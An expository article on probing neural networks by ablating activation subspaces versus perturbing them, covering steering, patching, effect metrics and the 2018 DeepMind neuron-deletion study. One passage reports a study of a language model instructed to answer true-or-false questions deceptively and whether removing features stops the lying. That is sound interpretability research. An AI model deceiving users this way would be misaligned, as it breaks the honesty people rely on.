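# Removing activation subspaces and perturbing activations as ways to probe a neural network's internals

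## Removing a representation and disturbing one

Each layer of a neural network turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list and passes it on. Researchers have two basic ways to test what some part of that list does. They can remove the part and see what the network can no longer do, or they can disturb it, by adding noise or pushing it in some direction, and see how much the output changes. These are different tests, not a strong and a weak version of the same one, and they can give conflicting results about the same representation.

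Removal as a method comes from brain research. *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* describes how Pierre Flourens cut out parts of animals' brains in the early nineteenth century and found that the animals lost coordination and balance when he removed the cerebellum. Neurologists later applied the same reasoning to patients with brain damage. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) reports that such lesion studies are still the benchmark for other methods because they provide evidence about causes. According to *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum*, Gall objected in Flourens's time that losing a function after a part is removed does not show that the part alone was responsible for it. The same objection applies to neural networks.

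### Activations, directions and projections

An activation is the vector of numbers a layer produces for one input or, in a language model, for one token (a word or piece of a word). Each coordinate is a hidden unit, also called a neuron. In image networks, researchers often remove a whole feature map, the grid of values that one filter produces across the image.

Most language models are transformers, in which a running vector called the residual stream passes through all the layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both take input from the stream and add their output back to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the stream at any layer as the sum of the input's initial vector and everything that earlier components have added. A change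 to the stream therefore reaches every later layer, which makes the stream a popular place to intervene.

Single neurons are often poor targets because many respond to several unrelated concepts. Neuron axes have some significance inside an MLP, because the nonlinear function there acts on each coordinate separately. The residual stream has no such special axes, and a property may lie along any direction. So researchers work with directions, which are unit vectors, and with subspaces. A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of one or more independent directions, and its rank is the number of those directions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that intervening on one neuron is the special case where the subspace lies along a single neuron axis.

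Many researchers doing this work hope that a network represents one property along one feature direction. Barez and colleagues treat this idea, the linear representation hypothesis, as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. The arithmetic of removal does not depend on the hypothesis, because one can project an activation onto any direction, meaningful or not.

Projection picks out the part of an activation that lies in a subspace. For example, a layer with three units might have the activation h = (2, 1, 2), and the direction of interest might be u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Their dot product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2, so the projection is 2u = (1.2, 1.6, 0). The remainder, (0.8, −0.6, 2), is at right angles to u. For a subspace with more dimensions, the projection is the sum of the projections onto perpendicular directions that span it. This sum can be computed by multiplying h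 by a single matrix P, so the projection is written Ph. The calculation is the same in real layers, which have hundreds or thousands of units.

### Every intervention adds a vector

We can describe any intervention on h by the vector d that it adds, so that the result is h′ = h + d. The table applies five interventions to the activation above.

| Intervention | d | h′ | Length of h′ |
|---|---|---|---|
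| Removal of u | −Ph | (0.8, −0.6, 2) | 2.24 |
| Noise | one random draw: (0.3, −0.4, 0.1) | (2.3, 0.6, 2.1) | 3.17 |
| Rotation, a quarter turn in the plane of the first two units | (−3, 1, 0) | (−1, 2, 2) | 3 |
| Rescaling by one half | −h/2 | (1, 0.5, 1) | 1.5 |
| Steering along u with strength 2 | 2u | (3.2, 2.6, 2) | 4.58 |

Removal, or ablation, sets d to cancel the activation's component in the subspace. The component can be replaced with zero or with another value; *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists alternatives such as the average over a dataset or the value from another input.

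On a single input, removal and steering can be identical: removing u from h means adding −2u, and so does steering with strength −2. They differ once there is a second input, say one whose dot product with u is 5. Removal brings both inputs to 0 along u, while steering brings them to 0 and 3, a difference that later layers can still use. This is because removal adjusts d to each input, whereas steering adds the same d to every input.

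Noise makes the added vector d random, usually with an independent Gaussian draw for each coordinate. The input's original value remains but is partly obscured. Usage of "ablation" varies, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) includes added noise along with replacement by zeros or means. Reserving the term for overwriting is safer, because weak noise leaves nearly all the information in the subspace, while overwriting removes everything the subspace held about the input.

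Rescaling multiplies the activation h by a number s, so d is (s − 1)h and the direction stays the same. Researchers can also rescale only part of the activation. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), an experiment on a model that handles images and text, one operator multiplies selected neurons by s. Setting s to zero knocks the neurons out, values between zero and one weaken them, and values above one amplify them. Even at s = 0.01, all the differences between inputs remain at a hundredth of their original size, but removal (s = 0) erases them.

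Rotating an activation changes its direction but keeps its length. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) shows that once the length is fixed, adding a vector and removing a direction both amount to rotations, with removal leaving the activation at 90 degrees to the removed direction. In the example, rotating h until it is at right angles to u gives (1.07, −0.80, 2.68), which is the result of removal rescaled to length 3. A rotation that leaves no component along a direction therefore counts as a removal of that direction.

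Steering changes length and angle together. In the table, it lengthens h from 3 to 4.58 and reduces its angle with u from 48 to 29 degrees. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two effects in seven language models. Probes, small classifiers that read a property from activations, performed about as well when every activation had the same length, and close to chance when they were given only the length. Length still affected how fluent the text stayed under strong steering, so two pushes that reach the same angle can do different amounts of unintended damage.

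Activation patching fits the scheme too. It replaces the projection with its value from a run on another input, so d is P(h_other − h). If the other input is chosen at random, this is a form of ablation called resample ablation. If the researcher chooses the input for a purpose, the patch inserts particular information.

### Readable, needed, sensitive, sufficient

People often confuse four questions about a representation: whether a property can be read from the activation, whether the network depends on it, how sensitive the output is to changes in it, and whether changing it is enough to change what the network does.

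Testing whether a property can be read from a network's activations requires no intervention. One trains a probe to predict the property and checks its accuracy, but high accuracy is only weak evidence that the network uses the property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes beat chance by a considerable margin even on a property that was distributed at random and unrelated to the network's task.

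*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to illustrate a more general problem with correlation. Suppose an activation accurately predicts whether a language model will refuse a request. The activation may cause the refusal, or it may be a by-product of some other concept, encoded in earlier layers, that drives both. Observation alone cannot distinguish these cases, but overwriting the activation can, because changing a by-product would not affect the refusal. A positive result supports only the claim that this intervention changes refusal under the conditions of the test, not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold on new kinds of prompt.

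To test whether a network depends on a representation, researchers remove it and see whether performance falls. Geiger and colleagues add that this shows whether the network uses a concept but not how. Small disturbances measure sensitivity, as does the gradient, the rate at which the output changes under a vanishingly small push. A network can be sensitive to a direction without depending on it, because its real activations may hardly vary along that direction. To test whether a representation is sufficient to produce a behaviour, researchers use patching or steering, in which they put in a new value and look for the matching change in behaviour.

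Removing a representation and perturbing it sometimes lead to the same conclusion. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), both methods showed that a language model depends on its count of the characters in a line to break the line at the right place. Compared with zeroing a random subspace of equal rank, zeroing the subspace that holds the count had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Changing the count within a subspace of rank 6 was enough to change where the model broke the line.

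They need not agree, and redundancy is the simplest reason. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, imagine two components, either of which can produce the right answer alone. Break one and nothing happens, so neither is necessary. Restore either one in a broken run and the answer comes back, so each is sufficient. If the answer requires both components, the pattern reverses. (They call the breaking step "noising", although it means patching in values from a corrupted prompt and involves no random noise.)

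*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for removals from a network's weights. In its example, the decision has a margin of 1, and removing any single component shifts that margin by one half, so the decision doesn't change. Patching any single component, which replaces its value with the value from a different input, does change the decision. Patching can have a larger effect because the gap between two inputs' values can be larger than the value that removal takes away.

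Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared readability, sensitivity and dependence in one model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They split its activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with a truth probe, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responded to each. The top 100 of each ranking had 12 features in common, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. Removing shared features flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. The three groups kept the same order on fresh data, but the rates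 for the first two were closer, at 12.2 and 8.5 percent, which leaves the size of the gap less certain than the order.

A property can also be readable from a model's activations but hard to change by editing them. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a model's states for complying with a user and for agreeing on the facts lay in distinct subspaces, yet adding a steering vector could not move one without the other. The researchers computed that vector from both states together, so the failure may be due as much to the vector as to the network.

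### Measuring the effect

These methods require a measure of how much the output changed. A classifier or language model gives every possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Accuracy is how often the right answer scores highest. Loss is typically the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, averaged over inputs. The logit difference is the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. KL divergence compares the output distribution before the intervention, p, with the one after it, q, by summing p × ln(p/q) over all answers; it is zero when the two are identical.

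These measures can make the same effect look large or small. Suppose there are two possible answers, and an intervention lowers the logit difference by 2 on each of two inputs, one where the network gave one answer a high probability and one where it gave both answers nearly equal probability.

| Measure | Confident input | Close call |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 → 2 | 1 → −1 |
| Probability of the right answer | 98% → 88% | 73% → 27% |
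| Loss | 0.02 → 0.13 | 0.31 → 1.31 |
| Right answer first? | yes → yes | yes → no |
| KL divergence | 0.07 | 0.46 |

Accuracy does not show the effect on the confident input at all. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures. When the measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most, because a transformer's components add to it roughly linearly. But when the network favours the wrong answer, any crude damage pulls the outputs towards uniform and so raises the logit difference, which looks like a recovery. Checking the two answers' logits separately exposes this. KL divergence can be computed without a right answer and detects changes that a task score misses, but it does not distinguish improvement from loss, and it also includes variation unrelated to the question.

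The direction in which answers change matters as well as the number that change. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 shared features, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Accuracy under the instruction to deceive did not rise from 40 percent. The removal had mostly made the model more inclined to answer "False", but a reader who saw only the number of changed answers might have concluded that it stopped the model from lying.

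A measure can also be too coarse to detect an effect. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) reports that removing or adding readable "empathy" directions, even at every layer, only partially shifted automated empathy scores. Its control experiment found that the scoring classifier could not detect differences as small as those steering produced in cognitive empathy, so the scores may understate the effect.

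## What a removal measures and what added noise measures

An intervention's effect on the output depends on how far it shifts the activation and how strongly the output responds to that shift. Researchers choose the size of the shift when they add noise. When they remove a component, the data determine the size, because a component that varies widely across inputs is typically further from its average. Removal therefore measures the output's sensitivity combined with the variation in the data, while noise of a fixed size measures only sensitivity.

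### The linear case

Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units, y = wᵀh, where w lists the weights and wᵀh is the dot product of w and h. A language model computes its logits this way from its last activation, after a normalisation step. Mean ablation replaces the projection Ph with its average over a dataset, Pμ. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the result as h′ = h + P(μ − h). The output then changes by −wᵀP(h − μ). Over the whole dataset these changes average to zero, so we square them first:

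Average squared change under mean ablation = wᵀPSPw

S is the covariance matrix of the activations. Its diagonal holds each unit's variance, the average squared distance of the unit's activation from its mean. The other entries are covariances between pairs of units, which are positive when the two tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls.

For noise, we draw a random number for each unit, independently, with mean zero and variance s², and keep the part of this random vector that lies in the subspace. The noise has the same spread in every direction of the subspace, and the data play no part in it:

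Average squared change under noise = s²wᵀPw

For a single direction u, noise gives (w·u)² × s² and mean ablation gives (w·u)² × v, where v is the variance of the activations along u. The shared factor (w·u)² is the output's sensitivity to u. Multiplying it by v gives the output's dependence on u, meaning how much of the output's variation across real inputs comes through u. The dependence is zero when v is zero, even if the output is highly sensitive to u.

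Statisticians draw the same distinction for models with uncertain inputs. Despite its name, the "total sensitivity index" that Kucherenko and Song (2016) discuss in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices* measures dependence. It is the share of the output's variance that involves a given input, alone or in combination with others. For independent, normally distributed inputs, this share is at most the input's variance times the average squared derivative, divided by the output's variance. The two are equal when the model is linear. Low sensitivity across the data therefore rules out strong dependence unless the input varies a great deal, but high sensitivity does not establish dependence.

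The bound does not apply directly to hidden units, because they are far from independent. Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that the other neurons in a layer typically determine a neuron's value almost completely.

High-variance directions and sensitive directions also differ in real language models. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured the angle between the direction that directly raises the logit of the model's predicted token and the main axes along which activations vary between prompts. Averaged over ten models and all layers, the angle was 84 to 87 degrees, depending on the set of prompts. At the final layer, where the output weights act directly, it was still 73 to 82 degrees. Guda suggests that models keep most of their variation in directions that have little direct effect on the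 prediction. The angles alone are weak evidence for that, since two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. But they do show that the directions with the most variance are a poor guide to the directions that most affect the next token.

### A toy network

A network with three hidden units shows how the tests differ. Its output is h1 + (h2 − 5). The unit h1 is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and h2 is always 5. The unit h3 is +3 or −3 with equal probability, but the output does not depend on it. The table gives the average squared change in the output when we intervene on one unit at a time. In the last column, the noise has the same variance as the unit it is added to.

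| Unit | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Noise, s = 1 | Noise scaled to the unit's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1: varies, used | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h2: constant, used | 25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| h3: varies, unused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We need both tests to tell h1, h2 and h3 apart. Mean ablation gives zero for both h2 and h3, so it doesn't show that h2 is connected to the output and h3 isn't. Fixed noise separates these two but gives the same result for h1 and h2, even though only h1 carries information about the input.

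Zero ablation makes h2 look like the most important unit in the network. The output needs h2 to be near 5, but h2 cannot help the network distinguish inputs. Replacing the projection with any constant Pc adds (wᵀP(μ − c))² to the squared change under mean ablation. For h2, replacing 5 with 0 adds 25. Li and Janson note that if the output is linear and the loss is squared error, the mean does the least damage of any constant. Resample ablation gives 2wᵀPSPw, twice the result for mean ablation, because the replacement varies as much as the original.

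Belrose and colleagues used mean ablation because a network may rely on a large, nearly constant component as an offset, and zeroing that component would make it look informative. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes components like this. In LLaMA2-7B, a few coordinates take very large values at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest averages about 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141, while a typical coordinate has a magnitude of about 0.2.

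Sun and colleagues overwrote these values at the layer where they first appear and measured perplexity, a score that rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Perplexity was 5.47 before the intervention, became infinite when they set the values to zero, and stayed at 5.47 when they set them to their means. Zeroing the same number of values of typical size did no harm, so the damage was specific to the large ones.

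Unlike h2, these values are not exactly constant. Under the linear formula, zeroing the largest would produce a squared change about 330 times that from mean ablation. Because this ratio is finite, the collapse under zeroing also reflects how later layers respond to an activation so different from the usual ones.

### Scaling noise to the data

The same coordinates show why s is hard to choose. Noise with s = 1 is negligible for a coordinate that varies by 141, but larger than the value of a typical coordinate. A common remedy is to scale the noise to each unit's variance, as Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) did in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, a study of image classifiers. If every unit receives independent noise with its own variance, the average squared change is the sum of wᵢ²Sᵢᵢ over all units. This puts the diagonal of S back into the measurement,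 so units that vary more count for more.

Scaled noise gives the sum of wᵢ²Sᵢᵢ over the units, which leaves out the covariances. Removing all the units gives wᵀSw, which adds a term wᵢwⱼSᵢⱼ for every ordered pair of different units. Suppose two units each have variance 1 and always take the same value. If the output adds them, removing both gives an average squared change of 4, while scaled noise gives 2 because independent draws partly cancel. If the output subtracts one from the other, their values cancel, so removing both changes nothing. Scaled noise still gives 2, because it creates differences between the units that no real input produces. Scaled noise can therefore understate or overstate dependence, and the two tests are sure to agree only when the units are uncorrelated.

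Noise can match the covariances too. One way is to pick another input at random and add its activation's deviation from the mean within the subspace, P(h_other − μ). For a linear output, the average squared change is then wᵀPSPw, the same as for mean ablation. But the original value remains part of the sum when noise is added, whereas mean ablation replaces it with the mean, so the two interventions do not do the same damage.

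### Equal changes, unequal damage

In the toy table, h1 has a score of 1 in every column. Suppose the network's only task is to report the sign of h1. Mean ablation sets h1 to zero on every input, which removes the sign, so the network's answer is right half the time. Noise causes a wrong answer only when it pushes h1 past zero, which happens with probability Φ(−1/s), where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below x.

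| Intervention on h1 | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Noise, s = 0.5 | 2.3% |
| Noise, s = 1 | 15.9% |
| Noise, s = 2 | 30.9% |
| Mean ablation | 50% |

With s = 1, noise and removal produce the same average squared change in h1, but the network still answers correctly 84 percent of the time under noise. No finite amount of noise reduces its accuracy to chance. Li and Janson classify added noise as only a partial ablation, and a network that performs well under it may still depend completely on the component.

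Redundancy complicates the comparison further. Suppose a second unit always equals h1, and the network's answer is the sign of their sum, which is now +2 or −2.

| Intervention, with s = 1 for noise | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Remove one copy | 0% |
| Noise on one copy | 2.3% |
| Independent noise on both copies | 7.9% |
| The same noise draw on both copies | 15.9% |
| Remove both copies | 50% |

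When two components are interchangeable, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's example, removing one changes no answers. The logit difference would still change, because removing one halves the sum of their contributions.

Adding noise to one copy does more harm than removing it, because removal only reduces that copy's contribution to zero, while a large enough noise sample can outweigh both copies and reverse the network's answer. So a component can look more important under noise than under removal, even though the network could do without it.

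Adding independent noise to both copies flips 7.9 percent of answers, about half the rate for a single unit without a copy. When the network adds the copies, the signal doubles, but the typical size of the noise grows only by a factor of about 1.4. Adding the same noise draw to both copies brings the rate back to 15.9 percent because the noise then doubles along with the signal, so the covariance problem also affects accuracy.

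Copies like these could arise from dropout, which switches off random units during training. Morcos and colleagues argue that dropout favors networks that copy information from one direction into several others. Such a network would keep working after losing some copies but fail once all of them were gone.

### Curved outputs

In most networks the output is not a weighted sum of a middle layer's units. For a small shift d, we can approximate a smooth output f by

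f(h + d) ≈ f(h) + gᵀd + ½dᵀKd

The gradient g is the slope of the output at h, and the matrix K is the output's curvature there. The gradient takes the place of w, but it varies with the input.

If d is noise with mean zero, the slope term averages to zero over many draws because opposite pushes cancel. This leaves an average change of ½s² times the total curvature of f within the subspace. The cancellation requires a smooth output, noise that does not depend on the gradient, and averaging the changes with their signs. If we square the changes first, the slope term survives and the average squared change is about s²gᵀPg. Small noise can therefore shift the loss a lot on individual draws while barely changing its average.

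This cancellation does not generally happen with removal. Suppose the output is h1², again with h1 = ±1, so it is always 1. Mean ablation lowers it to 0 on every input, while noise raises its average to 1 + s². The effects have opposite signs because removal takes away variation in h1 and noise adds to it. For removal, the slope term is −2 on every input, since the slope and the shift change sign together. The curvature term adds 1, which gives the true change of −1. An estimate from the gradient alone would be twice the true change. Li and Janson likewise note that gradients describe the network only near its current state and can give a misleading estimate of a component's overall importance.

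*Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2020) derives how noise on a network's activations changes its loss. For noise of variance s² at one layer, the main part of the average increase is ½s² times the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of JᵀHJ. J contains the sensitivity of each output to each unit, and H is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. For squared error, H is the identity matrix, so this part of the increase is ½s² times the sum of all the squared sensitivities.

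With the usual loss for classifiers, H depends on the probabilities the network assigns. When there are two possible answers, H equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability of either one. This is about 0.018 when the logit difference is 4 and 0.20 when it is 1, so the same small disturbance of the logit difference raises the loss about eleven times as much on a close call as on a confident answer. Camuto and colleagues confirmed that this main part outweighed everything they had left out, but they checked only networks at the start of training or in its first 100 steps. Their checks therefore provide little evidence about how well the approximation holds in a fully trained network.

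KL divergence is zero when nothing changes and is never negative, so it has no slope term under any intervention. For small changes, it grows with the square of the shift's length. This quadratic growth affects comparisons between removals of different sizes, and *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) reports a case where it reversed the result.

Noël removed sparse autoencoder features from a language model one at a time, and compared the rarest tenth of the features with a matched group from a randomised dictionary. Measured by raw KL divergence, removing the trained features had about 0.68 times the effect of removing the random ones, with a 95 percent confidence interval entirely below 1. After Noël divided each effect by the length of the vector removed, the ratio was 1.69, with an interval entirely above 1.

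Noël recommends reporting the effect per unit of length. That is reasonable for comparing sensitivity, but a feature's natural size is part of what the network loses when the feature is removed, so the raw effect is closer to a measure of how much the network depends on the feature. Dividing by length may also leave some influence of size, because the right divisor is the length squared if the changes are small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold.

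### Large changes and later layers

The expansion is accurate only for small changes. Removal is often a larger change than that, and noise can be too. For the output h1², the approximation s²gᵀPg gives an average squared change of 0.04 when s = 0.1, close to the true value of 0.0403. When s = 1, it gives 4, but the true value is 7. Some networks also have an activation plateau around the current state, where small perturbations have almost no effect on later layers but larger ones do.

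Real networks also depart from the linear predictions about removal. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their mean did more damage than setting them to zero, the reverse of what the formula for squared changes implies. This is possibly because many units in these classifiers are zero on most inputs, so the mean can be a value that hardly any real input produces.

Li and Janson studied GPT-2-small, a language model, on a task where it has to complete a sentence with the right name. For each component, they searched for the constant that did the least damage when it replaced the component's output. In a linear network with squared error, that constant would be the mean. In GPT-2-small, the typical component's best constant did only 33 percent as much damage as its mean and 11 percent as much as zero. So much of the damage from mean ablation came from the replacement value and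 not from the loss of information.

The formulas also treat everything after the intervention as fixed, but the effect of later layers depends on their input. Transformers, for example, rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each module. In the earlier example with h = (2, 1, 2), removing u shortened the activation from 3 to 2.24. Restoring its length would enlarge the remaining components by 34 percent, even though the researcher did not intervene on them. Noise tends to have the opposite effect. With s = 1 on all three units, it raises the average squared length from 9 to 12, and rescaling would then shrink the original signal by roughly 13 percent.

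Later layers can also compensate for a removed component, which researchers call self-repair. The measured effect of the removal then understates the component's contribution in the intact network. Weak noise may not trigger the same compensation, so the two tests can disagree by more than the variance of the data would explain.

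## Both tests on the same image classifiers: the 2018 DeepMind study

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind ran both tests on the same image classifiers to learn why some networks generalise to images outside the training set while others only memorise. Earlier work had shown that a large network can fit a training set even when its labels are random. Such a network has to store many unrelated answers, so the researchers expected it to use more of its capacity, and more directions in activation space, than a network that has learned a real pattern. They therefore expected damage to a random direction to be more likely to hurt the memorising network.

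### Networks and procedure

The DeepMind researchers used three networks: a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers for MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer residual network, or ResNet, for ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). To force memorisation, they shuffled the labels of a fraction of the training images. This kept the number of images per class the same but broke the link between image and label.

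For the removal test, the researchers clamped units to zero one after another in random order and recorded the accuracy as the number of clamped units grew. The resulting cumulative ablation curve starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at chance. They repeated this with ten random orders. They removed units from every layer of the MNIST network, but only feature maps from the last three layers of the other two networks. No network can predict shuffled labels on new images, so they measured accuracy on the training images, where all the networks started close to 100 percent.

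For the second test, the study added Gaussian noise to all units at once, scaled it to each unit's variance, and increased it step by step. It included this test because clamping units only tests directions along the unit axes, while adding noise to all units pushes the activation in a random direction.

The DeepMind researchers clamped units to zero because clamping them to their mean activation did more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks, even with a separate mean for every position in a feature map. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, also removed growing sets of units, but from fully connected networks, and in a few cases the mean did slightly less damage than zero. Ablation curves that use different replacement values are therefore hard to compare.

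### Results

The noise test covered only part of the study:

| Comparison | Networks | Tests reported |
|---|---|---|
| True and shuffled labels | All three | Removal on all three, noise on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| 200 networks with the same design and data | CIFAR-10 | Removal |
| 96 training settings, two runs each | CIFAR-10 | Removal |
| Three dropout rates | MNIST | Removal |
| With and without batch normalisation | CIFAR-10 | Removal |

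Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels, both when Morcos and colleagues removed part of the activations and when they added noise. With removal, shuffling more labels did not always lead to faster accuracy loss.

The 200 networks were all trained on true labels and differed only in their starting weights, the order of the training data and the learning rate. The five that generalised best withstood removal better than the five that generalised worst. Across all 200, networks with a larger area under the ablation curve tended to have a smaller generalisation error. Much of this trend came from a jump between separate groups of networks, which may reflect the kinds of solution that training found. The two measures were also correlated within groups.

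The strongest correlation came from 192 runs with different training settings. Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.914 between the area under the curve and test accuracy. The researchers then repeatedly drew 48 settings at random and picked the one with the largest area. It was the best setting 13 percent of the time and among the best five 83 percent of the time, compared with about 2 and 10 percent for a random pick. The area also began to fall during training when training loss and test loss started to diverge, so researchers might be able to use it to decide when to stop training without a separate test set. They tried this only on simple datasets.

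Networks trained with dropout rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent lost little accuracy until the share of removed units reached the rate used in training. Beyond that, networks trained on shuffled labels failed much sooner than those trained on true labels. This fits the idea that a memorising network stores just enough copies of what it memorises to withstand dropout. Networks trained with batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's values during training, were consistently more robust to removal than networks trained without it.

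### What the agreement between the tests added

The noise result rules out the explanation that memorising networks are fragile only along the directions of individual units. It adds less than it may seem to, for several reasons.

Clamping and noise act along different directions, and clamping overwrites information while noise obscures it. If the results had conflicted, it would have been unclear which difference was responsible. Comparing clamping with the removal of random directions would have isolated the effect of direction. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) later made this comparison in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* by rotating a layer's activations at random, zeroing one coordinate and rotating back. In their networks, removing a unit did more damage than removing a random direction, though the difference in overall accuracy was small.

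The researchers also scaled the noise to each unit's variance, which made the noise test more like removal. Noise of a fixed size would have been more likely to give results that differed from those of removal.

Another possibility is that memorising networks give the right answer by a narrower margin. A smaller disturbance in any direction would then change their answers, so they would look fragile in both tests even if they spread their information over as many directions as other networks. Accuracy curves cannot distinguish this from reliance on particular directions, but measuring logit differences before and after each intervention would help.

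For networks trained on true labels, the evidence linking robustness to generalisation comes only from removal tests, and later work suggests that the link does not hold across all designs. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) trained the same image classifier at several widths. With one common way of setting the starting weights, wider networks were much more resistant to random removal. With another, widening increased resistance far less, yet it did not reduce test accuracy in either case. The number of removable units also grew with width in networks trained on random labels, so a network can have many removable units without generalising.

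The idea of predicting generalisation from a damage curve has lasted better than the kinds of damage used in the 2018 study. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021) studied 550 image classifiers, nearly all of them almost perfect on their training data. They tried several disturbances, including Gaussian noise, but the classifiers' response to blending one training example with another best predicted the gap between training and test accuracy.

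### What a random order hides

Morcos and colleagues asked how likely random damage is to matter, and averaging over random orders measures this. But the average is little help in determining how importance is distributed among units. For example, suppose one network of 100 units depends entirely on one unit, while another of the same size loses the same amount of accuracy with every unit removed. After k removals, the first network has a k percent chance of having lost its essential unit, so both average curves follow the same straight line. In individual runs, however, the first network drops to chance accuracy in a single step. The spread between runs is therefore worth reporting along with the average.

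Real networks can be closer to the first case than they appear when filters are removed at random. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) ranked the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, by their estimated contribution to accuracy. Zeroing the top 10 cut accuracy from 74 to 38 percent, and zeroing the top 20 cut it to 8 percent. Zeroing 20 random filters did not change accuracy, which is unsurprising because there is only about a 2 percent chance that they include any of the top 20.

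Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found a more extreme case in language models. They added noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and zeroed them from the top of the list until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. In one model with 70 billion parameters, three neurons were enough. Asked for the capital of France, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 74 percent with one of them zeroed, 46 percent with two, and 0.0005 percent with all three. Part of the collapse may come from setting the neurons to zero rather than to their means. Ranking by absolute change favours neurons with large values, and Sun and colleagues found that zeroing huge activations wrecked a model that still worked when those activations were set to their means. Qin and colleagues report that they ruled out unusual scale as the explanation, but repeating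 the test with means would be a more direct check.

### The dispute over selective units

The 2018 study's most disputed claim concerned units that respond mainly to one class. Morcos and colleagues measured each unit's selectivity with an index. They took the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, subtracted its average on all other classes, and divided by the sum of the two averages. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity index of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

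They then removed units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with the resulting rise in test loss. The correlation was 0.095 on MNIST and −0.428 on CIFAR-10, where the negative relationship came mostly from early layers. Batch normalisation made networks more robust and their units less selective. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a summary for general readers, Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote that "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing ones.

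Zhou and colleagues replied within months that the result depended on averaging over classes. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a classifier of 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one class lowers the overall average by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. Looking for the worst-hit of 365 classes will always turn up some large drops by chance, but removing random directions did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing single units did.

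Zhou and colleagues agreed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much removing the unit affects overall accuracy. But they found that it was a good predictor of how much accuracy fell in the class most affected by the removal. A simple classifier given each unit's selectivity for every class correctly identified the most affected class 38 percent of the time.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports the same kind of test on small groups of units. Removing the 20 units most important for recognising ski resorts, out of 512 in the layer, cut accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4 to 53.5 percent, where guessing gives 50. Accuracy over all scenes fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 percent, so that measure alone would have hidden the effect almost completely. Removing the other 492 units instead left ski-resort accuracy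 at 77.7 percent. The 20 units were therefore close to both necessary and sufficient for this one distinction.

Ranking units from all layers together can also mislead. Amjad and colleagues found that units in deeper layers tend to carry more information about the class but are also more redundant. The least informative units in a combined ranking are mostly in the first layer, where removal does the most harm, so informative units look unimportant. Within a single layer, removing the most informative or selective units usually did more damage than removing random ones. This pattern held for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, but was less clear with batch normalisation. That may explain why Morcos and colleagues, who normally used batch normalisation in their convolutional networks, did not find this pattern even when they analysed layers separately.

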